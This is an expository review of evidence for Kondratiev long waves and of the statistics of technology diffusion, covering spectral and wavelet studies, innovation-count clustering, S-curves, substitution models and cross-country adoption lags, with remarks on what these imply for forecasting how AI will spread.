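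The 16 series are not 16 separate tests. The smoothed residuals for English prices and English bonds, for instance, are nearly mirror images of each other, with a correlation of −0.93. Kondratiev also first noticed the waves in these same figures. Finding them again with a better method shows that he described his data fairly, but it doesn't show that the pattern continues elsewhere.

Hecht also tested older data. English wholesale prices from 1661 to 1790 gave cycles of 49 to 58 years, depending on the method, but English wheat prices from 1600 to 1790 gave shorter ones. The model estimated their long cycle at 16 years, and the gaps between turning points averaged 32 to 39 years. Hecht attributes this to the volatility of wheat prices, which is plausible, but wheat was one of the most important goods in the economy of the time.

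Wavelet analysis is another way to look for cycles. Spectral analysis fits each sine wave to the whole record, so a war in one decade affects the result for every other decade. A wavelet is a short burst of oscillation that the analyst slides along the series and stretches to pick up slower movements, so it can follow a cycle whose length or strength changes. Hecht reports that in 2017 Marco Gallegati and colleagues applied wavelets to British, French and American prices from 1791 to 2012. The turning points they found were close to Kondratiev's, and the cycles averaged about 58 years in Britain and France and 50 in the United States.

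*"Structural" cycles in world economic growth* (2017) extends the method of *Long Waves in Prices*, which covered only prices, to world GDP from 1871 to 2015. It separates growth into bands of 2 to 4 years, 4 to 8, 8 to 16, 16 to 32, and 32 to 64, and treats the slowest band as the long wave. The wave peaks in about 1875, 1913 and 1975, with troughs in about 1892, 1952 and 2000. These dates match other chronologies fairly well. The gaps between peaks are about 38 and 62 years, but their average of 50 is not evidence for a fifty-year cycle, because the method puts only movements of roughly 32 to 64 years in that band.

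### Comparing growth between upswings and downswings

Bieshaar and Kleinknecht (1984), in *Kondratieff Long Waves In Aggregate Output?*, tested for long waves without searching for a fixed period. If long waves exist, they reasoned, output should grow faster in each supposed upswing than in the downswings on either side. They tested this on 11 series of industrial production or total output, two for the whole world and the others for six European countries and the United States. They used Mandel's dates for the turning points, with the latest peak moved to 1974.

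They fitted a constant growth rate within each phase and required the lines to meet at the turning points, so the trend forms a continuous zigzag. They then tested whether the slopes differed by more than chance would produce, allowing for the tendency of good and bad years to come in runs.

From the 1890s, most of the series passed the test, growing faster in upswings than in downswings. With turning points adjusted slightly to each country, American output grew 4.7% a year in the upswing of 1893 to 1909, 2.0% in the downswing of 1909 to 1936 and 3.9% in the upswing of 1936 to 1969. Before the 1890s the results were mixed. Belgian industry followed the expected pattern from the 1830s, and Italy and Sweden broadly did from the 1860s, but the world, French and German series did not. One world series even grew faster in the downswing of 1825 to 1847, at 3.9% a year, than in the upswing before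 it, at 2.6%. Britain, the first industrial economy, fitted the pattern only from the interwar period.

Bieshaar and Kleinknecht thought some earlier studies had failed to find a long wave because of the countries they covered. Van Ewijk had used Britain, France, Germany and the United States, and Bieshaar and Kleinknecht's own test also found little in those countries before 1890. They also pointed out that their test assumed the turning points rather than estimating them. Mandel had chosen those dates already knowing the history of growth, so the test finds differences between periods more easily than it should.

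Bieshaar and Kleinknecht's test shows that growth was fast before the First World War, slow between 1913 and the 1940s, and fast again until the early 1970s. Maddison described much the same phases, though he doubted that they followed a regular rhythm. Bieshaar and Kleinknecht accepted that each phase could have had its own historical cause, and that there were too few phases to prove a true cycle by statistics alone.

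### Sine waves, homicides and hurricanes

In *A Hard-Science Approach to Kondratieff's Economic Cycle*, the physicist Modis (2024) wanted evidence that did not depend on money. He drew sine waves with periods of 54 to 56 years over about a dozen series and measured how well they matched. The squared correlation between a series and the wave is the share of the series' variation that the wave accounts for.

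The fifty-year wave accounted for 8.3% of the variation around trend in British wholesale prices, the traditional evidence for the cycle. It accounted for 75% of the variation in homicides in the United States, 62% in American electricity use, 56% in Atlantic hurricanes and 22% in the percentage of women among Nobel laureates.

The price graph nevertheless looks persuasive, and Modis calls its visual evidence convincing. People looking at the graph match each bump with the nearest crest of the sine wave, even when the bump comes early or late. A correlation compares the two curves year by year, so these timing errors lower it. For example, a series with a perfect 56-year cycle that runs 14 years late, a quarter of the cycle's length, has zero correlation with the sine wave. British prices have risen and fallen at intervals that average 55.8 years, but the intervals are too uneven for prices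 to stay aligned with a regular cycle.

Some of that average may come from the smoothing. Modis took a 27-year moving average of prices and compared it with a 55-year moving average. The first average removes fast movements, and comparing it with the second removes very slow ones, so movements of about fifty years come through most strongly. A series with no cycle could therefore end up showing waves about that long.

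The match with homicides is much better, but the graph covers only two or three cycles. A sine wave with an adjustable period, height and starting point can fit a line that rises and falls twice fairly easily. A longer record, like that of British prices, is harder to match because the wave has to line up with more turns. There is also no obvious reason why the spread of steel or computers should make murder rates follow a 54-year cycle. If a good match were enough to show that a series belonged to the long wave, homicides would be far better evidence for it than prices.

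Modis tested how easily such matches arise by chance by comparing 25,000 random series with the record of sunspots, which has a well-known 11-year cycle. In 2.5% of cases the correlation was at least 0.45 in absolute value, not far below the average of 0.58 in the long-wave graphs. The sunspot record contained eight cycles, and he notes that chance matches would be more common with only two or three. They would be more common still if the random series had drifted as prices do, but in his series each value was independent of the previous year's. He finds the graphs visually compelling but concludes that the confidence levels are poor by scientific standards.

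### Which countries produce the wave

Korotayev, Bilyuga and Shishkina (2020) argue in *Which Countries Generate Kondratieff Waves in Global GDP Growth Rate Dynamics* that since about 1960 the long wave in world growth has come from developing countries. If new technology drives the wave, it should instead be clearest in the countries that develop the technology and use it first.

In rich countries growth has mainly slowed, and a linear downward trend accounts for 40% of its variation. A long wave appears only after subtracting that trend and taking a nine-year average, which is the procedure Kondratiev used and carries the same risks. In developing countries the wave is visible in the unprocessed figures. Growth there was high around 1970, fell, and then rose to a peak in the 2000s.

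Korotayev and colleagues connect the latest upswing with higher investment and with falling birth rates, which left each worker with fewer children to support. Neither depends on new inventions. Much of the growth in poorer countries comes from building roads, power stations and factories of kinds that rich countries have had for decades. The United States, where the microprocessor appeared in 1971, is among the countries where the wave is hardest to see.

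A long-wave theorist could reply that this is late diffusion, with technologies from earlier waves finally reaching most of the world's people. That is possible, but then the wave's timing would reflect when poorer countries became able to adopt old technologies, so it would be a poor guide to how fast a new technology spreads in the countries that invent it.

The group of countries where the wave should appear has also changed from one study to the next. Korotayev and Tsirel found that world growth before 1870 did not follow the pattern. It was 1.3% a year in the upswing of 1851 to 1875 and 1.7% in the downswing that followed. They attributed this to the collapse of China's economy during the Taiping Rebellion, and showed that growth in the West did fit, at 2.5% and then 2.2%. The evidence therefore comes from the West before 1870, the whole world after that, and mainly developing countries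 since 1960. Each change has a plausible historical explanation, but a hypothesis is very hard to refute if it can be applied to whichever group of countries fits. The most recent evidence also covers only about one cycle.

### What a cycle in GDP would reveal about one technology

Suppose that the 52-year cycle is real and that technology causes all of it. For simplicity, suppose also that one major technology arrives every 52 years and that each adds to output along the same S-shaped curve as it spreads. Growth will then rise and fall every 52 years whether each technology takes 25 or 55 years to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual use. The cycle's period therefore depends only on the time between arrivals, not on how fast each technology spreads.

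The height of the wave does contain some information about diffusion, because technologies that spread slowly overlap more and smooth out the total. For a logistic curve, the standard S-shape, the relation is approximately

*A* = 2*m* · *x* / sinh(*x*), with *x* = 4.49 *D*/*P*

where *A* is how far growth swings above and below its average, *m* is the average contribution of these technologies to growth, *D* is the diffusion time and *P* is the time between arrivals.

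Korotayev and Tsirel's wave raises and lowers world growth by about half a percentage point. A wave of that size implies a diffusion time of about 55 years if the technologies add an average of three percentage points a year to growth, and about 25 years if they add half a point. The cycle alone cannot show which is right, so a forecaster would need separate evidence on how much the technologies added to growth. Even then, the result would be a single diffusion time for all of them, which would not show whether any particular technology spread faster or slower than the rest.

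Real technologies do not arrive on a timetable or spread at the same speed. Silverberg describes a model in which innovations arrive at random, without long waves, and the economy responds to them after a delay. Total output still goes through slow swings. A researcher who dates those swings in the usual way will find that they correlate strongly with the rate of innovation, and could wrongly conclude that depressions cause innovation, even though output has no effect on innovation in the model.

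## Counts of major innovations and whether they cluster

From the 1970s, several researchers counted new technologies to find out whether they arrive on a schedule, which output figures cannot show. They listed basic innovations, meaning new products or processes important enough to create or transform an industry, and recorded the year a firm first sold each product or used each process commercially.

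If basic innovations come in bunches about fifty years apart, a forecaster can count forward from the last bunch to the next. If they come at random, the time since the last bunch doesn't help predict when more will come. They may also come in bunches at irregular intervals, in which case a forecaster should expect busy and quiet periods but could not date either.

### Mensch and the depression trigger

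The German economist Gerhard Mensch started the modern debate in 1975 with a book published in English as *Stalemate in Technology*. He argued that basic innovations cluster in the depths of depressions, such as those of the 1880s and the 1930s. In his account, companies in good times earn enough from their existing products that they improve those and avoid riskier ideas. Eventually their markets fill up, and profits fall far enough that investors turn to radical projects despite the risk. Other economists called this the depression-trigger hypothesis.

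In his 1940 review of Schumpeter's book, Kuznets considered two other reasons why innovations might bunch. Bold entrepreneurs might be so scarce that some periods had none, or the inventions they drew on might arrive in bunches. Mensch's data count against the second idea, because the inventions were spread more evenly than the innovations based on them. Rothwell, in a paper for a 1980 meeting on industrial strategy, took this as a sign that something else was forcing companies to bring inventions to market.

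Clusters of innovations need not be caused by depressions. The economist Jacob Schmookler argued in 1966, from patent records, that inventive activity follows growing demand, so it would increase in booms. Silverberg suggests that Schmookler and Mensch could both be right, because most patents cover small improvements and Mensch counted only radical breakthroughs.

Kuznets also objected that even if innovations do cluster, they spread at very different speeds. If ten innovations appeared in 1935 and took between 5 and 60 years to have their greatest effect, those effects would peak at different times between 1940 and 1995 and wouldn't produce a single boom. Silverberg replies that a few huge technologies can outweigh the rest. Railways and telephone networks require enormous investment, and the car led to motels, shopping centres and suburbs. This may well be right, but it makes simple counts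 less useful, because a list that counts the railway and the zip fastener equally doesn't show which innovations were large enough to move the economy.

Clark, Freeman and Soete criticised Mensch's list in 1981. Mensch had relied on *The Sources of Invention*, a 1958 book by Jewkes, Sawers and Stillerman, who did not intend their cases as a representative sample and were more interested in inventions than in innovations. Clark and colleagues also thought Mensch had used the book somewhat arbitrarily, and they disputed how he had dated the innovations. Dating is often a matter of judgement, and one compiler dates the steamship from its first commercial success while another dates it from its first Atlantic crossing.

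In their own account, innovations bunched mostly at the start of upswings, and when innovations spread mattered more than when they first appeared. Two years later they accepted that bunches might exist, but still saw no evidence that depressions caused the bunching.

Some long-wave researchers still use Mensch's counts. Modis compares them with a 56-year sine wave and finds a correlation of 0.59, so the wave accounts for 35% of the variation. But Modis's graph shows patents instead of innovations after 1960.

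### Broad waves or random variation

In *Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?*, Kleinknecht (1987) combined three lists of innovations, Mensch's, van Duijn's and one by Haustein and Neuwirth, to try to reduce the bias of any one compiler. An innovation that appeared on all three lists counted three times. The 311 cases formed two broad waves rather than Mensch's narrow bunches. Each wave came about 10 to 15 years before the matching wave in output that Bieshaar and Kleinknecht had reported.

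Kleinknecht found a similar pattern in the separate lists. The table gives the averages for Haustein and Neuwirth's.

| Years | Pace Kleinknecht expected | Basic innovations a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1861–1881 | Slow | 0.86 |
| 1881–1901 | Fast | 1.76 |
| 1901–1927 | Slow | 0.81 |
| 1927–1962 | Fast | 1.44 |
| 1962–1972 | Slow | 1.27 |

The first three changes were statistically significant, but the last was not. Kleinknecht found no waves before the middle of the nineteenth century, only a steady rise. He checked his results against a separate collection of about 1,000 breakthrough patents. Patents on products showed the same waves less clearly, while patents on production processes followed a different pattern. He accepted that there were too few waves to prove a cycle, but expected a new surge of radical innovations in the 1980s and 1990s.

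A year earlier, another economist, Solomou, had tested Mensch's and van Duijn's lists and concluded that the variation was random. Solomou and Kleinknecht disagreed partly because they divided up the years differently. Solomou tested van Duijn's list against Mensch's narrow clusters, while Kleinknecht used long periods that began 12 years before each change in output.

Silverberg objects to the approach in both studies because dividing a series this way may pick out stretches that were busy or quiet by chance. Solomou and Kleinknecht also both used tests designed for normally distributed data, but counts of rare events are not normally distributed.

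### What random arrivals look like

The right standard of comparison is a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently of one another at some average rate. If the average is λ events per period, the probability of exactly *k* events in a period is

*P*(*k*) = e^(−λ) λ^*k* / *k*!

If basic innovations arrive in this way at an average of two per decade, about 14% of decades will have none and another 14% will have four or more. A century has a 59% chance of containing at least one decade of each kind. Both kinds would occur by chance, though a historian would naturally look for a cause.

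In a Poisson process, a long gap between events does not make the next one any more likely. If technological revolutions followed such a process and occurred once every fifty years on average, the expected wait for the next would be fifty years whether the last had begun yesterday or a century ago. The wait would have a 90% chance of lasting between about 3 and 150 years.

Perez's five technological revolutions are more evenly spaced than chance would usually make them. The longest of the four intervals between them is less than twice the shortest, and four random intervals would be that similar only about 3% of the time. Something may space revolutions out, but the pattern could also come from how Perez chose them. She picked five breakthroughs from many to mark successive eras, and anyone doing that is unlikely to pick two that are five years apart. Long lists of innovations are a fairer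 test, because their compilers did not have to choose one for each era.

### Clusters without a rhythm

*Breaking the waves* (Silverberg and Verspagen, 2003) applies the Poisson standard to a new series that merges van Duijn's list with Haustein and Neuwirth's. The series counts each innovation once and uses the earlier date where the lists differ. It runs from 1764 to 1976 and has between zero and eight innovations a year.

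Innovations became more frequent over those two centuries, and a rising average alone makes the counts more uneven. Silverberg and Verspagen therefore let the average follow a curve and tested the variation around it. In a Poisson process the variance, a measure of how widely the counts are scattered, equals the mean. The actual counts were more scattered than that, and a negative binomial model fitted them significantly better. Its variance is

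λ(1 + αλ)

where α measures the extra clustering. When α is zero, the variance is the same as in a Poisson process. In the example with two innovations per decade, an α of 0.5 would raise the share of empty decades from 14% to 25%, and the share with four or more from 14% to 19%.

Basic innovations therefore cluster. However, the negative binomial model produces these clusters by chance, as if each period's rate of innovation were drawn at random, regardless of the rate in the previous period. Silverberg and Verspagen also tested whether clusters came at regular intervals and whether periods of frequent innovation tended to persist, and found no evidence of either. They concluded that people who thought clusters of innovations drove the long wave had "stretched the statistical evidence too far". The tests could have missed a weak rhythm, since 213 years contain only about four fifty-year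 cycles.

Using the same series, de Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, did find cycles. They modelled the average number of innovations in year *t* as

exp(*a* + *bt* + Σ[*c*ᵢ sin(2π*t*/*C*ᵢ) + *d*ᵢ cos(2π*t*/*C*ᵢ)])

which is a steady upward trend with sine waves of lengths *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on around it. They tried 66 lengths one at a time and kept the five that fitted best, which were 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. When they put all five into one model, the 13-year and 34-year cycles were not statistically significant. The 61-year cycle had a *p*-value of 0.0001, which would still be significant after a correction for having tried 66 lengths.

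The model with a 61-year cycle provides the best evidence for a long cycle in innovation counts, but it has two weaknesses. It assumes that the counts follow a Poisson process, but they vary more than such a process would allow, so the model overstates the cycles' statistical significance. It also assumes that the underlying rate grows by a constant 1% or so a year, whereas Silverberg and Verspagen found that a more complicated trend fitted better. The 61-year cycle may therefore be partly a product of the assumed trend, as Kondratiev's waves may be.

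Even if the cycles are real, they would be hard to use for forecasting. The innovation peak of 1814–1821 coincided with a peak in the long wave, but those of 1883–1886 and 1934–1936 came shortly before troughs. De Groot and Franses had expected innovations to peak at troughs, and concluded that they could not tell which pattern would hold in future.

### How random innovations could produce a fifty-year wave

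If innovations have no fifty-year rhythm, the slow swings in output need another explanation. Chance and slow diffusion may be enough. *Long waves and 'evolutionary chaos' in a simple Schumpeterian model* (Silverberg and Lehnert, 1993) describes an economy in which innovations arrive at random, as a Poisson process with a constant rate. Each innovation is a new kind of machine. Firms invest in each kind in proportion to the profit it earns, so the more profitable machines gradually replace the others. Growth in this economy fluctuates strongly over periods of 40 to 60 years, without a strict cycle. The fluctuations remained when Silverberg and Lehnert changed the model's settings and when they let the rate of innovation respond to profits.

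A simpler calculation shows how this can happen. If every innovation adds to output along the same logistic curve as it spreads, each adds most to growth when it is halfway to its eventual level of use, and little long before or after. Growth in any one year is then a weighted average of the effects of innovations from several decades, and this averaging produces Slutsky's effect.

If many innovations overlap, growth rises above its average about once every 3.2 diffusion times, or every 48 years if the diffusion time is 15 years. The fifty-year wave would then reflect how slowly technologies spread and would not be evidence of when they appear.

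The same process produces a delay. An innovation that starts at a thousandth of its eventual use takes about 1.6 diffusion times to reach half of that use, or 24 years if the diffusion time is 15 years. In Silverberg and Lehnert's study, innovation was almost uncorrelated with productivity growth at the same date but predicted growth 20 to 30 years later very well.

Silverberg's later description of the work indicates that these correlations, including the figure of 20 to 30 years, come from the simulated economy and not from historical data. The same model produced the misleading link between slumps and innovation that Silverberg warns of, so the pattern Mensch noticed does not prove that depressions trigger innovation.

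A forecaster can expect a delay between a major innovation and its largest effect on growth, but should not assume it is always 20 to 30 years. In the simpler calculation, the delay is about 8 years for a technology with a diffusion time of 5 years and about 63 years for one with a diffusion time of 40. Silverberg also reports that Franke, using a similar model in 2001, found that cycle length depended on how long the equipment associated with each innovation lasted. A forecast for AI therefore needs evidence about how fast AI is spreading and how quickly firms replace the equipment and software it displaces.

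Forecasters should not expect technological revolutions on a fixed schedule, because innovations cluster irregularly and a simulated economy can produce swings of about fifty years even when innovations arrive at random. The fact that more than fifty years have passed since Intel's first microprocessor is not evidence that another technological revolution is due, or that AI is one.

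## How long past technologies took to spread

Researchers can measure how fast a single technology spreads without deciding whether long waves exist. They record its users, output or market share each year and fit a curve to the figures. In *Long Waves, Technology Diffusion, and Substitution*, Grubler and Nakicenovic (1991) used such curves to defend the idea of long waves. They argued that the major transport networks and energy sources followed one another at intervals of about fifty years. Economists have since measured the spread of technologies across more than a hundred countries without using long waves.

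### The S-curve and its ceiling

In the 1950s the economist Zvi Griliches studied how American farmers took up hybrid corn. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), treat this work as the starting point of the theory of diffusion. Farmers planted hybrids on a small part of their land at first, then on rapidly more of it, and finally on almost all of it. On a chart, the hybrid share of the acreage forms an S. The usual formula for such a curve is the logistic:

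*F* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *F* is the technology's level of use in year *t* as a share of its eventual level, *t*₀ is the year it reaches half that eventual level, and *b* sets how fast use spreads.

The diffusion time gives the growth rate directly. Under this formula the ratio *F*/(1 − *F*), the part of the spread completed divided by the part still to come, grows at the constant rate *b*. When *F* is 10% the ratio is 1 to 9, and when *F* is 90% it is 9 to 1, so it multiplies by 81 in between. If *D* is the diffusion time, then

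*b* = ln 81 / *D* ≈ 4.39 / *D*

*Time for a Change* (Grubler 1995) estimates that American canals took 31 years to go from 10% to 90% of their final extent, and surfaced roads took 64. This period is called the diffusion time. The canal network therefore grew by about 14% a year at first and the road network by about 7%. Growth slows as a network fills up, falling to half the initial rate at the halfway point. Going from 1% to 50% takes about as long as going from 10% to 90%, so a technology with a diffusion time of 30 years needs about 30 years to get from its first few users to half its eventual users.

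One explanation for the S-shaped adoption curve is that people copy one another. New users appear fastest when there are many existing users to learn from and many non-users left to persuade. Another explanation is that firms differ in size and skills, so a technology becomes worthwhile for some long before others. News by itself can travel fast. In 1830 English farm workers began smashing threshing machines, and a later version of *Time for a Change* calculates that the cumulative number of attacks rose from 10% to 90% of its final total in 13 days.

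Fitting the curve also requires a ceiling, the level of use at which the spread will stop. The ceiling for canals is easy to check, because Grubler's fitted value of about 4,000 miles is close to the 4,053 miles that the network reached in 1851. While a technology is still spreading, the ceiling is an estimate. Suppose 5% of households own a product in one year and 20% own it ten years later. If every household will eventually want one, the diffusion time is 28 years, and the product will reach 90% of its ceiling 33 years after the first observation. If only a quarter of households will ever want one, the diffusion time is 16 years, and the product will reach 90% of its ceiling after 13 years. Both curves fit the two observations equally well. The same problem arises with any technology in its early years, including AI.

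### When one technology replaces another

Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, avoided guessing the ceiling by modelling a new technology's share of a market instead of the amount in use. They assumed that a new technology that starts to displace an old one eventually replaces it completely, and that its rate of gain depends on how much of the market the old one still holds. The result is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, which fitted the data very well in a wide variety of cases.

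The best-known case is the replacement of horses by cars. Grubler and Nakicenovic put its diffusion time in the United States at about 15 years, and Grubler later put it at 12. By 1930 horses had almost vanished from American roads. Catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, also spread through the American car fleet with a diffusion time of 12 years. Grubler's likely explanation is that horses and cars both have working lives of about ten to twelve years.

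If owners replace a twelfth of their vehicles each year and all switch at once to buying only the new kind, its share will rise from 10% to 90% in 9.6 years. A diffusion time of 12 years is therefore close to the fastest possible, unless owners scrap vehicles before they wear out.

The figure of 12 to 15 years covers only the car's replacement of the horse. After 1930 there were few horses left to replace, but people began to use cars for commuting and for long journeys they had previously made by train. The number of American cars kept growing for the rest of the century, reaching about 150 million by the mid-1990s. A forecaster who applied the horse figure to all car use would have expected growth to end about sixty years too early.

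More than two technologies often compete at once. Nakicenovic extended Fisher and Pry's model so that a technology's share can rise, level off and then fall as something newer arrives. In Britain's merchant fleet, steamships displaced sailing ships and then lost out to motor ships, with a diffusion time of about 70 years. In the United States, as many as four steelmaking processes have competed at once, and diffusion times have differed by a factor of more than three even within that industry. Replacing the old crucible process took less than 20 years, while the electric arc furnace, which melts scrap, took nearly 70 years to spread.

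### A fifty-year rhythm in infrastructure

Grubler and Nakicenovic worked at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna. Their most striking evidence came from American transport. By their fitted curves, the canal network grew fastest in 1836, the railway network in 1891 and the paved road network in 1946, at intervals of 55 years.

Changes in American energy supply were similarly spaced. Feed for working animals stopped gaining market share in the 1870s, coal around 1920 and oil in the early 1970s. Oil passed 1% of the market in the first of those periods, natural gas in the second and nuclear power in the third. These dates are close to the price peaks that long-wave theorists had found.

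Grubler and Nakicenovic compared railways in the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Austria-Hungary and Russia. Countries that started later built faster, and most of the networks stopped growing in the 1920s. They concluded that the long wave is easier to see in the dates when technologies stop spreading than in the dates when they start. In their account, technologies belong to groups that depend on one another, as cars depend on roads and oil pipelines. A whole group fills its markets at about the same time, and the crisis that follows makes room for the next group.

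This is the most direct link anyone has drawn between long waves and measured diffusion. But the spacing doesn't indicate how long each network took to spread. The diffusion times of canals, railways and roads were 31, 55 and 64 years, so they doubled while the spacing stayed the same. Grubler attributes the increase to size, since the railway network was about ten times as long as the canals and the road network about a hundred times. New energy sources had a diffusion time of about 90 years in the United States and 100 worldwide, nearly twice the interval between them.

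The rhythm is inferred from two intervals between the halfway points of three transport networks in one country. If telegraph lines, electricity grids and water mains had been included, the rhythm would have had to fit more dates. The date for roads also depends on an estimate of the network's final size, because roads, unlike canals and railways, were still growing in 1991. If the road network eventually became a quarter larger than Grubler and Nakicenovic assumed, its halfway point would move from 1946 to about 1953, and the second interval would be 62 years.

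If the 55-year interval had held after 1946, a fourth network should have been growing fastest in 2001. Grubler and Nakicenovic speculated that high-speed rail, then new in France, might be the start of one, but the United States had almost no high-speed rail in 2001. A supporter could choose the internet instead, but anyone choosing in hindsight can probably find a network that fits. Silverberg compares the search for economic cycles to gamblers seeing patterns in a roulette wheel, and warns that a past pattern need not repeat or have any single mechanism behind it.

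When Grubler and Nakicenovic combined a larger collection of technologies, the dates fitted less well. They found three groups, which filled their markets around 1865, 1930 and 1995. These dates are 65 years apart, not 55, and the last was still in the future when they wrote. They matched the dates to the peaks of the long wave. The 1930 date is close to van Duijn's peak of 1929, but it is at least ten years later than Kondratiev's, and 1995 is 15 years later than even Goldstein's late date of 1980.

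The regularity also comes mostly from large systems. Grubler and Nakicenovic collected 265 cases of diffusion in the United States, including some social changes such as the spread of literacy. Diffusion most commonly took 15 to 30 years, but a few cases took up to 300. The mean was 41 years, and the standard deviation was about as large, at 42. IIASA's own researchers had studied 117 of the cases, with a mean of 57.5 years, so the other 148, which came from other people's publications, must have averaged about 28. Choosing different cases can thus double the average, and the cases IIASA chose gave an average closer to the length of a long wave.

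Grubler and Nakicenovic also averaged the growth rates of their 117 cases year by year and got a curve with peaks and troughs near some of the usual long-wave dates. Technologies that arrive at random can produce the same kind of swings, so the curve adds little evidence for long waves. The researchers did not try to show what caused the pattern, described the clustering as "not very rigid", and thought the results could not be conclusive until someone had established how the technologies in each family were linked. Their curves are good evidence that big infrastructures take several decades to build, but much weaker evidence that new ones arrive at regular intervals.

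### How long technologies took to reach each country

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) measured how long after invention 15 technologies were adopted in 166 countries, using data covering two centuries. The technologies were passenger and freight railways, passenger and freight aviation, cars, trucks, steam and motor ships (counted as one), telegraphs, telephones, mobile phones, personal computers, the internet, electricity, a steelmaking process and MRI scanners. The average lag was 45 years. An earlier draft (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) gave an average of 47 years and a median of 35, which means that some very slow cases raise the average.

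They did not look up when each country bought its first steamship. They inferred the date from the shape of the curve, which in a simplified form is

ln *Y* = *p* + *qt* + *r* ln(*t* − *v* − *L*)

where *Y* is how much of the technology the country uses, *v* is the year of invention and *L* is the adoption lag. The numbers *p*, *q* and *r* set the height of the curve, its long-run growth and how sharply it bends. The last logarithm rises by 0.69 between the first and second years after the technology arrives, but by only 0.02 between the fiftieth and fifty-first. If use is still climbing steeply after an allowance for growth in national income, the country must have started recently. For merchant steam and motor ships the method gives arrival dates of 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

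The method often fails. Nearly a third of the estimates implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention. Comin and Hobijn discarded these and some imprecise estimates, keeping 836 of 1,278. In some of the discarded cases, records began long after the technology arrived, and in others civil war or decolonisation had distorted the curve, so the average could be too high or too low.

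An average over 166 countries is also a poor guide to the leading economies. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, which makes the American lag for steamships 25 years. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) puts the average steamship lag for all countries at 110 years. The paper applies a similar method to 25 technologies in 139 countries, adding older ones such as cotton spindles and newer ones such as heart surgery. The average lags ranged from 130 years for spindles to 6 for the internet, with an overall average of 42.

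### Shorter lags for newer technologies

The lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country has shortened for two centuries. In Comin and Hobijn's draft, the lag was on average 4.3 years shorter for each decade later a technology was invented. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so computers and post-war globalisation did not start it. Comin and Mestieri fitted a percentage decline, which keeps the lag from falling below zero. Their trend implies that a technology invented in 1850 took about 29 years to reach a typical Western country and 58 years to reach a typical country elsewhere. A technology invented in 1950 took about 14 and 20 years, respectively.

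Lags may look shorter for recent technologies partly because Comin and Hobijn's data end in 2003. The internet, which Comin and Mestieri date to 1983, could not have shown a lag of more than 20 years by then, and any country still without it was missing from the average. The cutoff cannot explain the whole trend, because lags also differ greatly among much older technologies. Spindles, which date from 1779, had an average lag of 130 years, and cars, which date from 1885, had one of 36 years, though both had been spreading for more than a century by 2003.

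The definition of invention also affects the measured lag. Fink and colleagues, who added six recent technologies to the data, found an average lag of 2 years for fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks and 56 years for solar power. They counted 4G from its commercial launch in Norway in 2009, but solar power from the creation of the silicon cell at Bell Labs in 1954. Counting from commercial launch leaves out the time between invention and first commercial use, which was typically 15 to 40 years for several hundred major innovations, according to the later version of *Time for a Change*.

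Still, recent technologies can spread slowly, as solar power (56 years), electric cars (37) and wind power (23) show. In Comin and Hobijn's draft, differences between technologies accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in lags, and differences between countries for less than a third, with some overlap. A forecaster's choice of comparable technologies therefore matters more than the choice of countries.

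### Arriving and being used

A technology can arrive in a country and remain rare there, so Comin and Mestieri separately estimated how intensively each country uses a technology after adopting it. On a chart of telephone lines relative to national income, a longer adoption lag moves a country's curve to the right, and less intensive use moves it down. Comin and Mestieri assumed that the curve bends in the same way everywhere. When they relaxed this assumption, they could not reject it for 94% of country-technology pairs.

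On average, non-Western countries used a technology 47% as intensively as Western ones. Adoption lags in rich and poor countries have converged, but the gap in intensity grew by about 0.5% for each year later that a technology was invented. Comin and Mestieri calculate that differences in lags and intensity together explain three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000. Slow adoption contributed most to that growth in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use contributed most in the twentieth.

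Fink and colleagues found the opposite for the newest mobile networks. Developing countries used 4G 35% more intensively than rich countries, but the 4G figures count everyone who lives within range of a network, whether or not they use it.

A short diffusion time does not mean heavy use. Grubler found that cars spread faster in countries that took them up later, but those countries ended up with fewer cars per person. The United States had almost 600 cars per thousand people in the mid-1990s, Britain about 400 and Japan about 300. Diffusion time runs from 10% to 90% of each country's own ceiling, so a country with a low ceiling can reach 90% quickly.

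*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that technologies no longer follow a logistic S-curve once the data include intensity, or how much each adopter uses them. A company can keep buying computers long after its first, so there may be no fixed ceiling. Fisher and Pry's market shares avoid this problem because they cannot exceed 100%, but curves for the number of cars or the length of a road network do not.

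### The technologies that failed

All these data sets cover almost only successful technologies, because technologies that few people bought rarely have long statistical records. Comin and Mestieri chose the 25 technologies, out of a collection of 104, that had records from both rich and poor countries going back to each technology's early years. They assumed these 25 were representative of all technologies invented in the period.

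Grubler writes that a realistic history of innovation would consist mostly of "non-starters". Sparks from wood-burning locomotives set fire to American forests and towns, and inventors patented more than a thousand devices to catch them. None solved the problem, which ended only when diesel and electric locomotives replaced steam. A study of how railway technologies spread would include the diesel locomotive but leave out these devices.

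Leaving failures out of the historical record distorts estimates of whether a technology will spread more than estimates of how fast. Suppose that 40 out of 100 promising technologies reach wide use after 20 years and the other 60 never do. A forecaster who relies on histories of only the 40 will expect wide use within 20 years and be wrong 60% of the time. Estimates of speed can also be too high, because researchers may mistake a very slowly spreading technology for a failure and leave it out. Nuclear power was the newest source in Grubler and Nakicenovic's energy sequence. About forty years after the first American commercial reactor opened, nuclear power supplied some 20% of the country's electricity, and Grubler considered its further spread highly uncertain.

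### Household goods and production systems

Computer diffusion looks much faster if researchers count every firm with at least one computer than if they measure the share of work done on computers. A family that buys a telephone can use it the same day, and statisticians then count the household as an adopter. But a company that buys ten computers may keep doing most of its work on paper, because it has to retrain staff and change procedures before it can stop. Gains in output per hour may take longer still.

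Data sets differ in how many household goods they include. Stokey (2018) notes that an earlier data set covering 23 developed countries has many consumer goods and a lot of missing data. An average adoption time from such a data set would partly reflect how quickly families buy things, which is a poor guide to how quickly industries reorganise.

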